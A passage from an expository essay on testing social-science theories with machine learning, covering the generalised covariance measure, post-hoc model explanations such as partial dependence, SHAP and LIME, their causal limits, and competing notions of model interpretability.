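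A weaker curve needs a larger sample to produce a false result. If $X$ and $Y$ each equal $0.2Z^2$ plus the same noise as before, the coefficient of $X$ is about 0.07. A study of 100 people would probably not find it significant, but in a study of 10,000 it would be about seven standard errors from zero. A researcher who suspects this particular curve can solve the problem by adding $Z^2$ to the regression. Breiman's simulations suggest that many would not suspect it, because standard checks missed all but extreme curvature.

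### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test that keeps the logic of a regression coefficient, which is a slope between residuals, but drops the straight lines. They call it the generalised covariance measure (GCM). For single variables $X$ and $Y$ and any number of variables in $Z$, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Predict $X$ from $Z$ with any regression method, such as a random forest, and keep each person's residual.
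2. Predict $Y$ from $Z$ in the same way and keep those residuals too.
3. Multiply each person's two residuals to get $R_i$.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{R}}{\text{standard deviation of the } R_i}$$

5. Reject independence at the 5% level if $T$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the example with $Z^2$, a good regression method learns the curve. The residuals are then close to $e_1$ and $e_2$, which are uncorrelated, so the false positive disappears.

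The denominator also matters. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each $Z$ multiplied by independent standard normal noise. Both have an average of zero at every value of $Z$, so a linear model of the averages is correct, but both residuals vary more when $Z$ is far from zero. The standard test of partial correlation assumes that the product of the residuals has variance 1, but the variance is 3. In large samples, the test therefore rejects true independence about 26% of the time instead of 5%. The GCM avoids this error by estimating the variance from the products themselves.

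For the GCM to be valid, the two regressions must be accurate enough together. Let $A_X$ and $A_Y$ be the mean squared differences between the predictions and the true conditional averages. Apart from mild conditions on the noise, the requirement is that

$$n \, A_X A_Y \to 0$$

as the sample grows. The errors matter through their product because a mistake in predicting $X$ does lasting damage only where the researcher also mispredicts $Y$. Otherwise it multiplies pure noise and averages out. With 10,000 people, noise of variance 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the mistakes can shift $T$ by as much as 1, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 17%. With errors of 0.001, the shift is at most 0.1, which is harmless. (Estimating the size of an effect with machine learning depends on a similar product.)

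It is enough for each error to fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$. By the formula for smooth functions, a general method guarantees this with up to three variables in $Z$. With ten, the product of the two errors falls only as $n^{-4/7}$, so the researcher has to assume additivity or some other structure. The theorem therefore applies to the GCM too. Shah and Peters demonstrate this with boosted trees, a relative of random forests, by letting $X$ and $Y$ follow the same rapidly oscillating curve in $Z$. At each sample size they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they found a curve that oscillated fast enough to make the test reject too often.

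The researcher gains an assumption that is easier to judge. Shah and Peters concede that choosing a good regression method is, mathematically, just as impossible in general, but statisticians have experience with it and can compare methods by how well they predict. They can try a straight line, and if it predicts as well as a forest, they lose little by using it.

The GCM can also miss real dependence because it averages over $Z$. With a yes-or-no treatment, it gives groups the same weights as the regression coefficient did in the two towns. If the course had lowered test scores by 3.6 points in Town A and raised them by 10 in Town B, the weighted effects would have cancelled and the GCM would have had no power to detect the dependence.

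### Newer versions

Several later tests are designed to detect dependence that the GCM misses. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, review two of them. The weighted GCM gives people different weights depending on $Z$, so that opposite effects need not cancel. The projected covariance measure replaces $X$ or $Y$ with a function of that variable and $Z$, chosen to reveal dependence. Bergen and colleagues' own test compares many nonlinear transformations of $X$ and $Y$ at once and works with any suitable regression method. With tree-based regressions, it frequently outperformed established tests in their simulations, though it still averages over $Z$.

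He and colleagues found that when researchers tune a test to target the places where dependence seems strongest, they may pick out places where their regressions are inaccurate. In their simulations, such tuning increased power but could also greatly increase false positives when there were few data for training the regressions. They think these regression errors explain failures in practice better than hidden digits do.

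Athey and colleagues study treatments that may affect many outcomes at once. They reverse the usual regression and test whether the outcomes improve predictions of who received the treatment, given the covariates. One of their tests correlates the residuals of the treatment with the residuals of this prediction, much like the GCM. Another uses known treatment probabilities and is valid at any sample size, as in the lottery example. In simulations with varied or non-normal effects, their tests often had more than double the power of a joint test of linear regression coefficients. But these tests show only that some effect exists, and most hypotheses in the social sciences also predict its direction.

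Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, examine what happens when $Z$ is a text or an image. Researchers then usually replace it with an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network, which may leave out something that affects both $X$ and $Y$. The lost information acts as an unmeasured confounder. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent given the full text, the correlation between their residuals is

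$$|\lambda|\sqrt{R_X^2 R_Y^2}$$

where $R_X^2$ and $R_Y^2$ are the shares of the residual variance that the full text would have explained, and $\lambda$ is the correlation between the two missing parts. If the embedding misses 10% for each variable and the missing parts coincide, the false correlation is 0.1, which is enough to reach significance with about 400 observations. In an experiment with computer-generated text for which independence was exactly true, every embedding that Thams and Lundborg tried biased the test, including the internal states of the language model that had written the text. Their remedy is a test that rejects only when the correlation exceeds a tolerance that the researcher declares in advance. The data can show that a proposed tolerance is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough.

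## Can explanations computed after training replace coefficients?

The generalised covariance measure lets a researcher test for dependence with a random forest, but it doesn't show how much wages rise with skill or whether the rise levels off. A regression coefficient at least gives a direction and a size. To get something similar from a forest or a network, researchers treat the fitted model as a function, feed it chosen inputs and summarise its predictions. This summary is a post-hoc explanation, which is information extracted from a model after training without reading its parameters directly. It describes the whole model's behaviour, so it doesn't require elementwise representation.

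### Four common summaries

The four imaginary applicants are useful again here, because the regression equation

$$f = 4 + 1.5M + 0.5T$$

reproduces all their wages exactly, so it is easy to see what each summary adds.

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average prediction when everyone receives the same value $x$ of one input $j$ and keeps their own values of the others:

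$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,\, x_{i,-j})$$

$x_{i,-j}$ stands for person $i$'s other inputs. If all four applicants had 5 points of skill, their average predicted wage would be 11.75 dollars, and with 6 points it would be 13.25. The difference is the skill coefficient, 1.50. Analysts can also draw a separate curve, called an individual conditional expectation curve, for each person. If these curves have different shapes, the model contains moderation.

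Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one input among the people in the data:

$$VI_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

$L$ is the loss, such as the squared error, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is person $i$'s data with a shuffled value of input $j$. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a linear regression with squared error, the score averages twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the input, which gives 9 for skill and 0.125 for training. Because the formula squares the coefficient, the score is the same whether an input raises or lowers wages, so it can't test a hypothesis about the direction of an effect.

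SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. The share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $p$ is the number of inputs, $S$ runs over all sets of inputs without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for someone of whom the analyst knows only the inputs in $S$. In effect, the analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive division has three properties they consider desirable. For instance, the shares must add up to the prediction.

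Dev's predicted wage is 16.50 dollars, which is 3.25 above the average. If the analyst treats the inputs as independent, as much software does to save computation, skill gets 3.00 of this and training 0.25. But Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for what one input reveals about another. Trained applicants tend to be more skilled, so learning only that Dev took the course raises the expected wage to 15.00. Under this definition, skill gets 2.375 and training gets 0.875, three and a half times its earlier share for the same model and applicant.

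LIME approximates the model near one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate artificial inputs $z$ around the person's own input $x$, record the model's predictions and look for a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few variables, that makes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

small. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls with the distance between $z$ and $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. (For texts and images, $g$ uses simplified inputs, such as whether a word is present.) Applied to a linear regression, the method can simply return the coefficients. The nearest-neighbour model is harder, because its prediction for untrained applicants jumps from 10.00 to 13.00 dollars at 5 points of skill and is flat on either side. For someone with 5.5 points, a narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of zero and a wider one a positive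 slope. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling of neighbours is itself a source of uncertainty.

| Summary | Question it answers about the model |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | What is the average prediction if everyone has this value of the input? |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose if this input is scrambled? |
| SHAP | How much does each input contribute to the gap between this prediction and the average? |
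| LIME | Which simple equation best imitates the model near this person? |

These questions are all about the model. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model to find its faults from scientific inference, which aims to learn about the world. LIME has done well as an auditing tool. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

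### Breiman's hepatitis patients

Breiman used permutation importance for scientific inference. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 variables for each. To compare methods, Breiman repeatedly left out a random tenth of the patients, fitted a model to the rest and averaged the errors on the patients left out:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Calling everyone a survivor | 20.6% |
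| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 or variable 17 | 14.3% each |

In the full logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard errors. An analyst would normally call them the most important, but a regression with only these two did worse than predicting that everyone would survive. In the forest, variables 12 and 17 had the highest permutation importance. Either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they are highly correlated and each can replace the other.

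Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had repeated an earlier analysis of these patients on 500 resamples of the data, and none of the four variables originally selected was selected in more than 60% of them. They concluded that nobody should take the selection very seriously. Breiman attributes this instability to the correlation between variables 12 and 17, just as correlated home characteristics made the lasso's selections unstable. Variable 12 or 17 was selected in seven of the ten resamples whose selections Diaconis and Efron published.

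Breiman concludes that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. The example supports this for prediction, since variables 12 and 17 carry most of the usable information about who will die and the coefficients of the full regression did not show this. But the example is weak evidence against the logistic form. Logistic regression made fewer errors with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables, which suggests that the full regression had too many coefficients for 32 deaths. Breiman's own plots from the forest also show that the probability of death is almost linear in each of the two variables. The sample is small too, and the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight patients.

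The analysis does not identify causes. Variable 12 might contribute to death, or it might be a symptom of liver damage that kills patients in some other way. If it is a symptom, changing it would not save anyone, however well it predicts. And if one of the two variables is a cause and the other a by-product, their predictive importance can't show which is which.

### When partial dependence is a causal effect

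Partial dependence has a closer connection to causes. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that its formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to compute a causal effect from observational data. For a treatment $T$ and a set of control variables $C$, the adjustment is

$$E(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \int E(Y \mid T=t,\, C=c)\; dP(c)$$

The researcher finds the average outcome at $T=t$ for each value of the controls, then averages these over the whole population. Partial dependence computes the same quantity if the model predicts $E(Y \mid T, C)$ accurately, which is why averaging a flexible model's predictions gave the correct average effect in the two towns.

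The equality gives a causal effect only if the model's other inputs are the right controls. Pearl's criterion requires that the treatment affect none of them and that together they block every "back-door path", a route between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Roughly, they must account for all the confounding without creating any. Zhao and Hastie therefore require causal knowledge in addition to a good model and a plot.

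Zhao and Hastie try this on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Air pollution probably doesn't cause the other recorded attributes, such as the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre, so the first condition seems reasonable. In the partial dependence plots of three learners, prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the data set's scale, then drop. The original study of these data had assumed that the value of a house changes smoothly with air quality. The plots are a useful challenge to that assumption because they show a threshold that a straight line would have hidden. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or some remaining confounder in the most polluted areas does.

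The first condition fails in a simple variant of the training study. Suppose that the course, which the office assigns at random, raises skill by 2 points, each point raises wages by 1.50 dollars, and training has no other effect. The course then raises wages by 3 dollars. But if skill is among the inputs, the best possible prediction is

$$E(Y \mid T, M) = \text{constant} + 1.5M$$

The fitted model does not use training, so the partial dependence on training is flat. A linear regression on training and skill also gives training a coefficient of zero. This is the usual problem of controlling for a mediator, and both methods give the correct effect of 3 dollars once the researcher removes skill from the inputs. With skill included, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it assigns training 1.50 dollars, half the effect, because it averages over the two orders in which the analyst can reveal the inputs.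 Training gets the whole effect when it comes first and none when skill comes first.

The flat line does correctly show that training has no effect on wages other than through skill, provided that skill and wages have no unmeasured common causes. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that partial dependence always shows a direct effect of this kind on the model's predictions, with the other inputs kept at their observed values. They propose adding a causal model of the inputs. In the training example, this model would state that the course adds 2 points of skill. The analyst would therefore raise skill along with training before predicting, and the plot would rise by 3 dollars. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of the added causal model.

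In their own example, parents' income raises school funding, which raises graduates' starting salaries, but income also has a direct negative effect on salaries. When they trained a random forest on simulated data from this system, its partial dependence plot rose with income, although the true direct effect was negative. A plot can therefore show the wrong sign even when it plots the right quantity.

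### Pregnant men

A likely reason for the wrong sign is that income and funding rise together, so the data contain hardly any rich families at poorly funded schools. Partial dependence still uses the forest's predictions for such families. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, lists partial dependence and permutation importance among the most popular ways to interpret a model. It explains that shuffling an input, as permutation importance does, breaks the input's relationship with the outcome. Shuffling also breaks the input's relationship with the other inputs. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model includes sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men about as often as on pregnant women.

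Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends linearly on ten inputs, of which only the first two are correlated with each other. The first five have a coefficient of 1, so they should be equally important. When the correlation was 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked the first two above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. They ranked the inputs correctly when there was no correlation, while linear regression did so in both cases.

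A second simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is strongly correlated with it. Where there are data, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on $x_1$, as they should. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree predicts an average taken from one end of the data or the other, so the predictions there also vary with $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into those corners, so $x_2$ looks important even though the outcome does not depend on it.

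The comparison favours linear regression because the true relationship was linear, and a straight line extrapolates correctly only in that case. If wages levelled off at high skill, a linear model would also make wrong predictions in the empty corners, and with more confidence. But the objection is serious for theory testing, since the variables in a social theory are usually correlated. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and retraining the model, or shuffling the input only among people with similar values of the other inputs. These remedies change the question being tested. For example, if an analyst removed variable 12 from the hepatitis data and retrained the forest, accuracy would probably hardly fall, because variable 17 would take its place. That would show that variable 12 is dispensable, but the original forest may still have used it.

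### What an attribution leaves open

SHAP can also mislead when a model has only one input. Suppose a model predicts a wage of 10 dollars for people with no training, 16 for those with 20 hours and 13 for those with 40 hours, and that each group is equally large. The average prediction is 13. With one input, SHAP attributes the whole difference between a prediction and the average to that input. Someone with 20 hours therefore gets an attribution of +3 for training, although another 20 hours would lower the prediction. Someone with 40 hours gets an attribution of zero, although cutting the hours to 20 would raise the prediction by 3 dollars. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible and still mislead, and a reader could easily take the +3 to mean that training helps and the zero to mean that it makes no difference.

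*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treat each input separately when the model has no interactions. If the model could be any function from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, a user who sees only the attribution can't do better than random guessing at questions like whether raising the input would raise the prediction. This is because, for any attribution, the class contains two models with that attribution, one whose prediction rises with the input near the person in question and one whose prediction falls.

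This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks than on the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard data sets. SHAP was close to random guessing there too. LIME and the model's gradient (its slope at the person's own values) could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and suggests attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead. For the hepatitis patients, that would mean one score for variables 12 and 17 together.

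The theorem does not apply to linear models, where an attribution is the coefficient times the person's distance from the average. Analysts can still learn how a flexible model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. For example, to find out whether more hours of training would raise someone's predicted wage, an analyst can enter more hours and check whether the prediction rises.

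Even a perfect answer of this kind may have no causal meaning. Bonvini and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the outcome causes the input. A model could predict people's wages quite well from the price of their cars, and car price would score high on any measure of importance, but giving someone an expensive car would not raise their wage. Bonvini and colleagues suspect this kind of misreading is common but say they have not checked.

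### Starting from the question

Freiesleben and colleagues accept most of these objections but think that researchers can still learn from such summaries if they begin with a question about the world instead of the model. They call a summary designed this way a property descriptor, and they construct one in five steps. Their imaginary researcher, Laura, goes through them with the network that predicts mathematics grades:

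1. Laura states the question formally. What is the expected mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade, $E(Y \mid X_p)$?
2. She checks that a perfect predictor could answer it. A perfect network would give the expected grade for every combination of inputs, and averaging over the other inputs among students with the same Portuguese grade gives $E(Y \mid X_p)$.
3. She turns this calculation into a procedure that she can apply to any model, so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
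4. She estimates the answer from data. Since grades are noisy, she adds copies of the students with Portuguese grades up to 3 points higher or lower, and averages the network's predictions at each grade.
5. She quantifies the uncertainty, both from the limited data used for averaging and from the network's own errors.

Laura finds that mathematics grades rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Outside that range the confidence intervals are wide because few students have such grades. The linear regression had a single slope of 0.77 for the whole scale, which did not show how little evidence there was at the ends.

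Laura's procedure is a conditional version of partial dependence. Ordinary partial dependence gives every student the same Portuguese grade and keeps their other characteristics, however unlikely the combination. The conditional version averages only over the characteristics that students with that grade tend to have. Freiesleben and colleagues consider conditional versions necessary for scientific inference because they avoid unrealistic combinations. That is right for questions about association, but for causal questions it depends on the role of the other inputs. With accurate models, the two versions give these differences between trained and untrained applicants:

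| Situation | True effect | Partial dependence | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated people volunteer, and motivation is an input | 3.50 | 3.50 | 5.50 |
| Random assignment, effect only through skill, and skill is an input | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

The conditional version always reproduces the plain difference between the groups, so it removes no confounding even if the model includes the confounder. Freiesleben and colleagues say that their descriptors reveal only associations unless the researcher adds causal assumptions, and they cite Zhao and Hastie's result as one way to add them.

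Laura could also have computed the plain difference without a network, by averaging the actual mathematics grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model mainly when outcomes are hard to obtain but inputs are plentiful, for instance when thousands of students have Portuguese grades but few have taken the mathematics exam. They advise against using the model if a researcher can compute the quantity more reliably in another way.

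The fifth step is the hardest. Most of Laura's uncertainty comes from the network, and the interval that includes it is valid only if the learning method is unbiased. This means that its predictions would be correct on average over many training samples. Nobody can test this assumption, and it is doubtful for most flexible learners. The lasso is designed to shrink its coefficients, and forests average over neighbouring cases, because a little bias often makes predictions more accurate. Researchers have begun to treat importance scores as statistical estimates too. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025), for example, compares selection methods by their statistical efficiency, or how much data each needs for a given precision. But a narrow interval around a biased estimate is worse than a wide one, and bias matters as much as precision when testing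 whether training raises wages.

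## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

Researchers who test theories with regressions often justify the choice by saying that linear models are interpretable. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning researchers routinely call models interpretable but seldom define the word, and that they seem to mean different things by it. Some mean transparency, an understanding of how the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm works. Others mean post-hoc explanation.

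### The whole, the parts and the training

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The wage equation $f = 4 + 1.5M + 0.5T$ is simulatable. Dev has 8 points of skill ($M = 8$) and took the course ($T = 1$), so his predicted wage is 4 + 12 + 0.5 = 16.50 dollars. The small network $3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x)$ is also simulatable, but a regression on 150 characteristics of a home is not. Simulatability depends mainly on size, so a compact network can be more transparent than a regression with hundreds of terms. Lipton therefore concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable in themselves.

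A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the wage equation, the coefficient 1.5 is the difference in pay associated with one more point of skill, but a single weight in a neural network usually has no such explanation. The inputs must also be understandable. If an analyst replaces twenty questionnaire answers with five computed scores that nobody can name, the regression is still linear, but its coefficients no longer mean much.

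Algorithmic transparency is about how a model is trained. Linear regression provably has a unique solution on any dataset in which no input is an exact linear combination of the others, so two analysts who fit the same equation to the same data get the same coefficients. Training a deep network relies on heuristics that work well in practice but lack this guarantee, and two runs that start from different random weights generally produce different networks.

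A post-hoc explanation gives reasons for a model's output without describing how the model produced it. A network that classifies a tumour as malignant might list the most similar tumours in its training data, and an analyst could likewise justify a regression's wage prediction by pointing to similar applicants. Lipton notes that people are interpretable only in this sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can trace how the doctor's brain arrived at it, and the reasons may not match the actual process.

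### Are linear models more interpretable?

Lipton agrees that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks in the sense of algorithmic transparency, but not in general. A linear model with many inputs is no longer simulatable. It may also lose decomposability if it has to predict as well as a network. A network can use raw measurements, such as a patient's hourly temperature, while a linear model often needs inputs that an analyst has built from them with elaborate formulas. Lipton cites earlier work on medical records in which linear models came close to a network's accuracy only by using such inputs and so losing decomposability. Networks have an advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because people can visualise their internal representations or use them to find similar cases.

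Readable weights can also mislead. Lipton's example is that the association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that half the population is vulnerable in one of these ways, and that vaccination lowers everyone's risk by 3 percentage points:

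| | Share vaccinated | Flu risk if unvaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 80% | 30% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 5% | 2% |

A linear regression of flu on vaccination and vulnerability gives vaccination a coefficient of −3 percentage points. Without vulnerability, the coefficient is +12, because 22% of vaccinated people catch flu and only 10% of unvaccinated people do. Both equations are simulatable, decomposable and easy to fit, and both coefficients correctly describe an association, but only the −3 equals the effect of vaccination.

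Credit scores show the same problem in practice. Lipton reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. One input is the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as much as before. This raises their score but not their ability to repay. In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton adds that people blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that all models trained for prediction share. Lipton writes that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining which real-world processes its predictions depend on.

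Lipton nonetheless concedes that linear models appear to have the better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so. It may be partly because linear models have been in use for longer. Wright was computing path coefficients a century ago, whereas deep networks had been in wide use for only a few years when Lipton wrote. Linear models also have the advantage of giving researchers a coefficient for each hypothesis, but other models can include a quantity suited to testing a hypothesis too, such as the slope that Farrell and colleagues built into their network for loan demand.

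### Why anyone needs an interpretation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They point out that many systems don't need it, such as software that sorts letters by postal code, which long experience has shown to work. In their view, the need arises when people cannot fully formalise the problem. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they cannot do the same for a goal that was never written down.

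Scientific understanding is one of their cases. Scientists have no complete definition of knowledge for an algorithm to maximise, so the best they can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. For example, an engineer may train a model to predict engine failures when the aim is to build a better car.

This argument applies better to exploring data than to testing a theory. Someone who wonders why wages differ can't say in advance what a good answer would look like. But a researcher who wants the average effect of training on the wages of all applicants has already defined the estimand, so any method that estimates it well will do. Even then, the researcher usually doesn't have a complete list of confounders or fully know whether the measurements capture the constructs. Inspecting a model can help with both problems. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk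 of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was right, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. A doctor who saw a negative weight on asthma would immediately suspect a missing variable, but could miss the same pattern inside a neural network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also complain that claims of interpretability rest on a feeling of knowing it when one sees it. They propose three kinds of test:

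- **Real tasks.** Experts do their actual work with the model, for instance doctors making diagnoses, and the researcher measures whether they find more errors or learn new facts.
- **Simplified tasks.** Laypeople do something easier, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to change for the output to change.
- **Formal proxies.** No people take part. The researcher measures a property such as the number of nonzero coefficients, ideally after experiments with people have shown that this property matters.

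Calling a regression interpretable because it is linear uses a formal property as a proxy for interpretability. A test with a real task would be more convincing. For example, researchers could simulate data with known causes, give social scientists either a regression or a network with explanations, and count how often each group reached the right conclusion about a theory.

### What testing a theory requires

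Decomposability comes closer than the other properties Lipton describes to what a test requires. To test whether familiarity raises trust, Gefen and colleagues needed a number that would be near zero if it did not. They did not need to work out a student's predicted answers in their heads. Algorithmic transparency made the number easier for others to reproduce, but did not establish what the number meant.

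The case for decomposability, however, applies only to the part of the model that the theory is about. If age is only a confounder in a study of training, the researcher has to adjust for it accurately but doesn't need a readable coefficient. Westreich and Greenland's stroke example suggests that readers would often misinterpret such a coefficient anyway.

The number also need not be one of the model's parameters. In the two towns, averaging the differences between predictions with and without training gave the right answer when the regression coefficient did not. Lipton would class this averaging as post-hoc. The coefficient, however, was decomposable in Lipton's sense, because it has an intuitive description: "the association between training and test scores, given the town". Testing a theory therefore requires a quantity, inside the model or computed from it, whose value the theory restricts.

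### An experiment with apartment prices

Even if readable coefficients are not strictly necessary, they might help people understand a model and notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. A control group had no model, and everyone else had the help of a linear regression. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. They chose the models and apartments to make the predictions the same in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

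After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

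The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was clearly too much. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who did not, even though they could have worked out that the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. Those with the readable two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average.

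Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, and got much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw none. So a model with readable parts can still overwhelm its readers. In the third experiment, participants priced the apartments before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, seeing the coefficients made people worse at this again, except when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The researchers think the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

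The participants were laypeople judging single cases. A social scientist reading a regression table has more training and a different aim, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether coefficients are useful for testing theories. But they do count against the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

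In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use a formal proxy for interpretability instead of testing human participants. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally fewer steps to answer certain questions about its models' decisions. The models they study take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

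Suppose an office admits applicants to a course if

$$3a + 2b + 2c + d \geq 4$$

where each letter is 1 if the applicant meets some criterion and 0 otherwise. Someone who meets the first three criteria scores 7 and gets in. What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse this decision? Because each input contributes separately, one can remove the largest contributions first. Without $a$ the score is 4, which is still enough, and without $a$ and $b$ it is 2. The answer is two changes, and the same method works quickly for thousands of inputs.

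In a network, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so the two changes that matter most separately need not be the best pair. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely, no method can answer it quickly in every case. They obtained these results for three questions:

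| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | easy | harder still |
| If only some inputs are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | easy | hard | hard |

This supports the popular view that linear models are easier to explain than networks, but only for the first two questions. For the third, linear classifiers have no advantage by this measure, although a good approximation is easier to compute for them. Barceló and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on the questions chosen, and that their results describe the worst case and do not offer a definitive notion of interpretability.

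The third question is the most relevant to theory testing because it resembles partial dependence, but researchers don't need an exact count. They can average the predictions for a few thousand people from their sample, which is quick for any of these models and accurate enough unless a yes is extremely rare. So the computational advantage of linear models mostly matters for explaining individual decisions, which a rejected applicant needs much more than a researcher with a general hypothesis does.

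### Should researchers drop the word?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is a useful concept. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that the term has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Krishnan argues that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem makes people overlook other ways to reach those ends. A summary of the same title by Pedeferri (2021) highlights the difference between a causal account and a justification. Someone who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes their firing neurons has explained what caused the answer without justifying it. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

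Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that Krishnan's argument is too hasty, because interpretability may be valuable in itself, and even if it is only a means, it may be useful for many purposes, like money. Krishnan's advice still seems sound for theory testing, because "the model is interpretable" can refer to any of Lipton's notions, whereas others can check a specific claim such as "this number would be zero if the theory were true".

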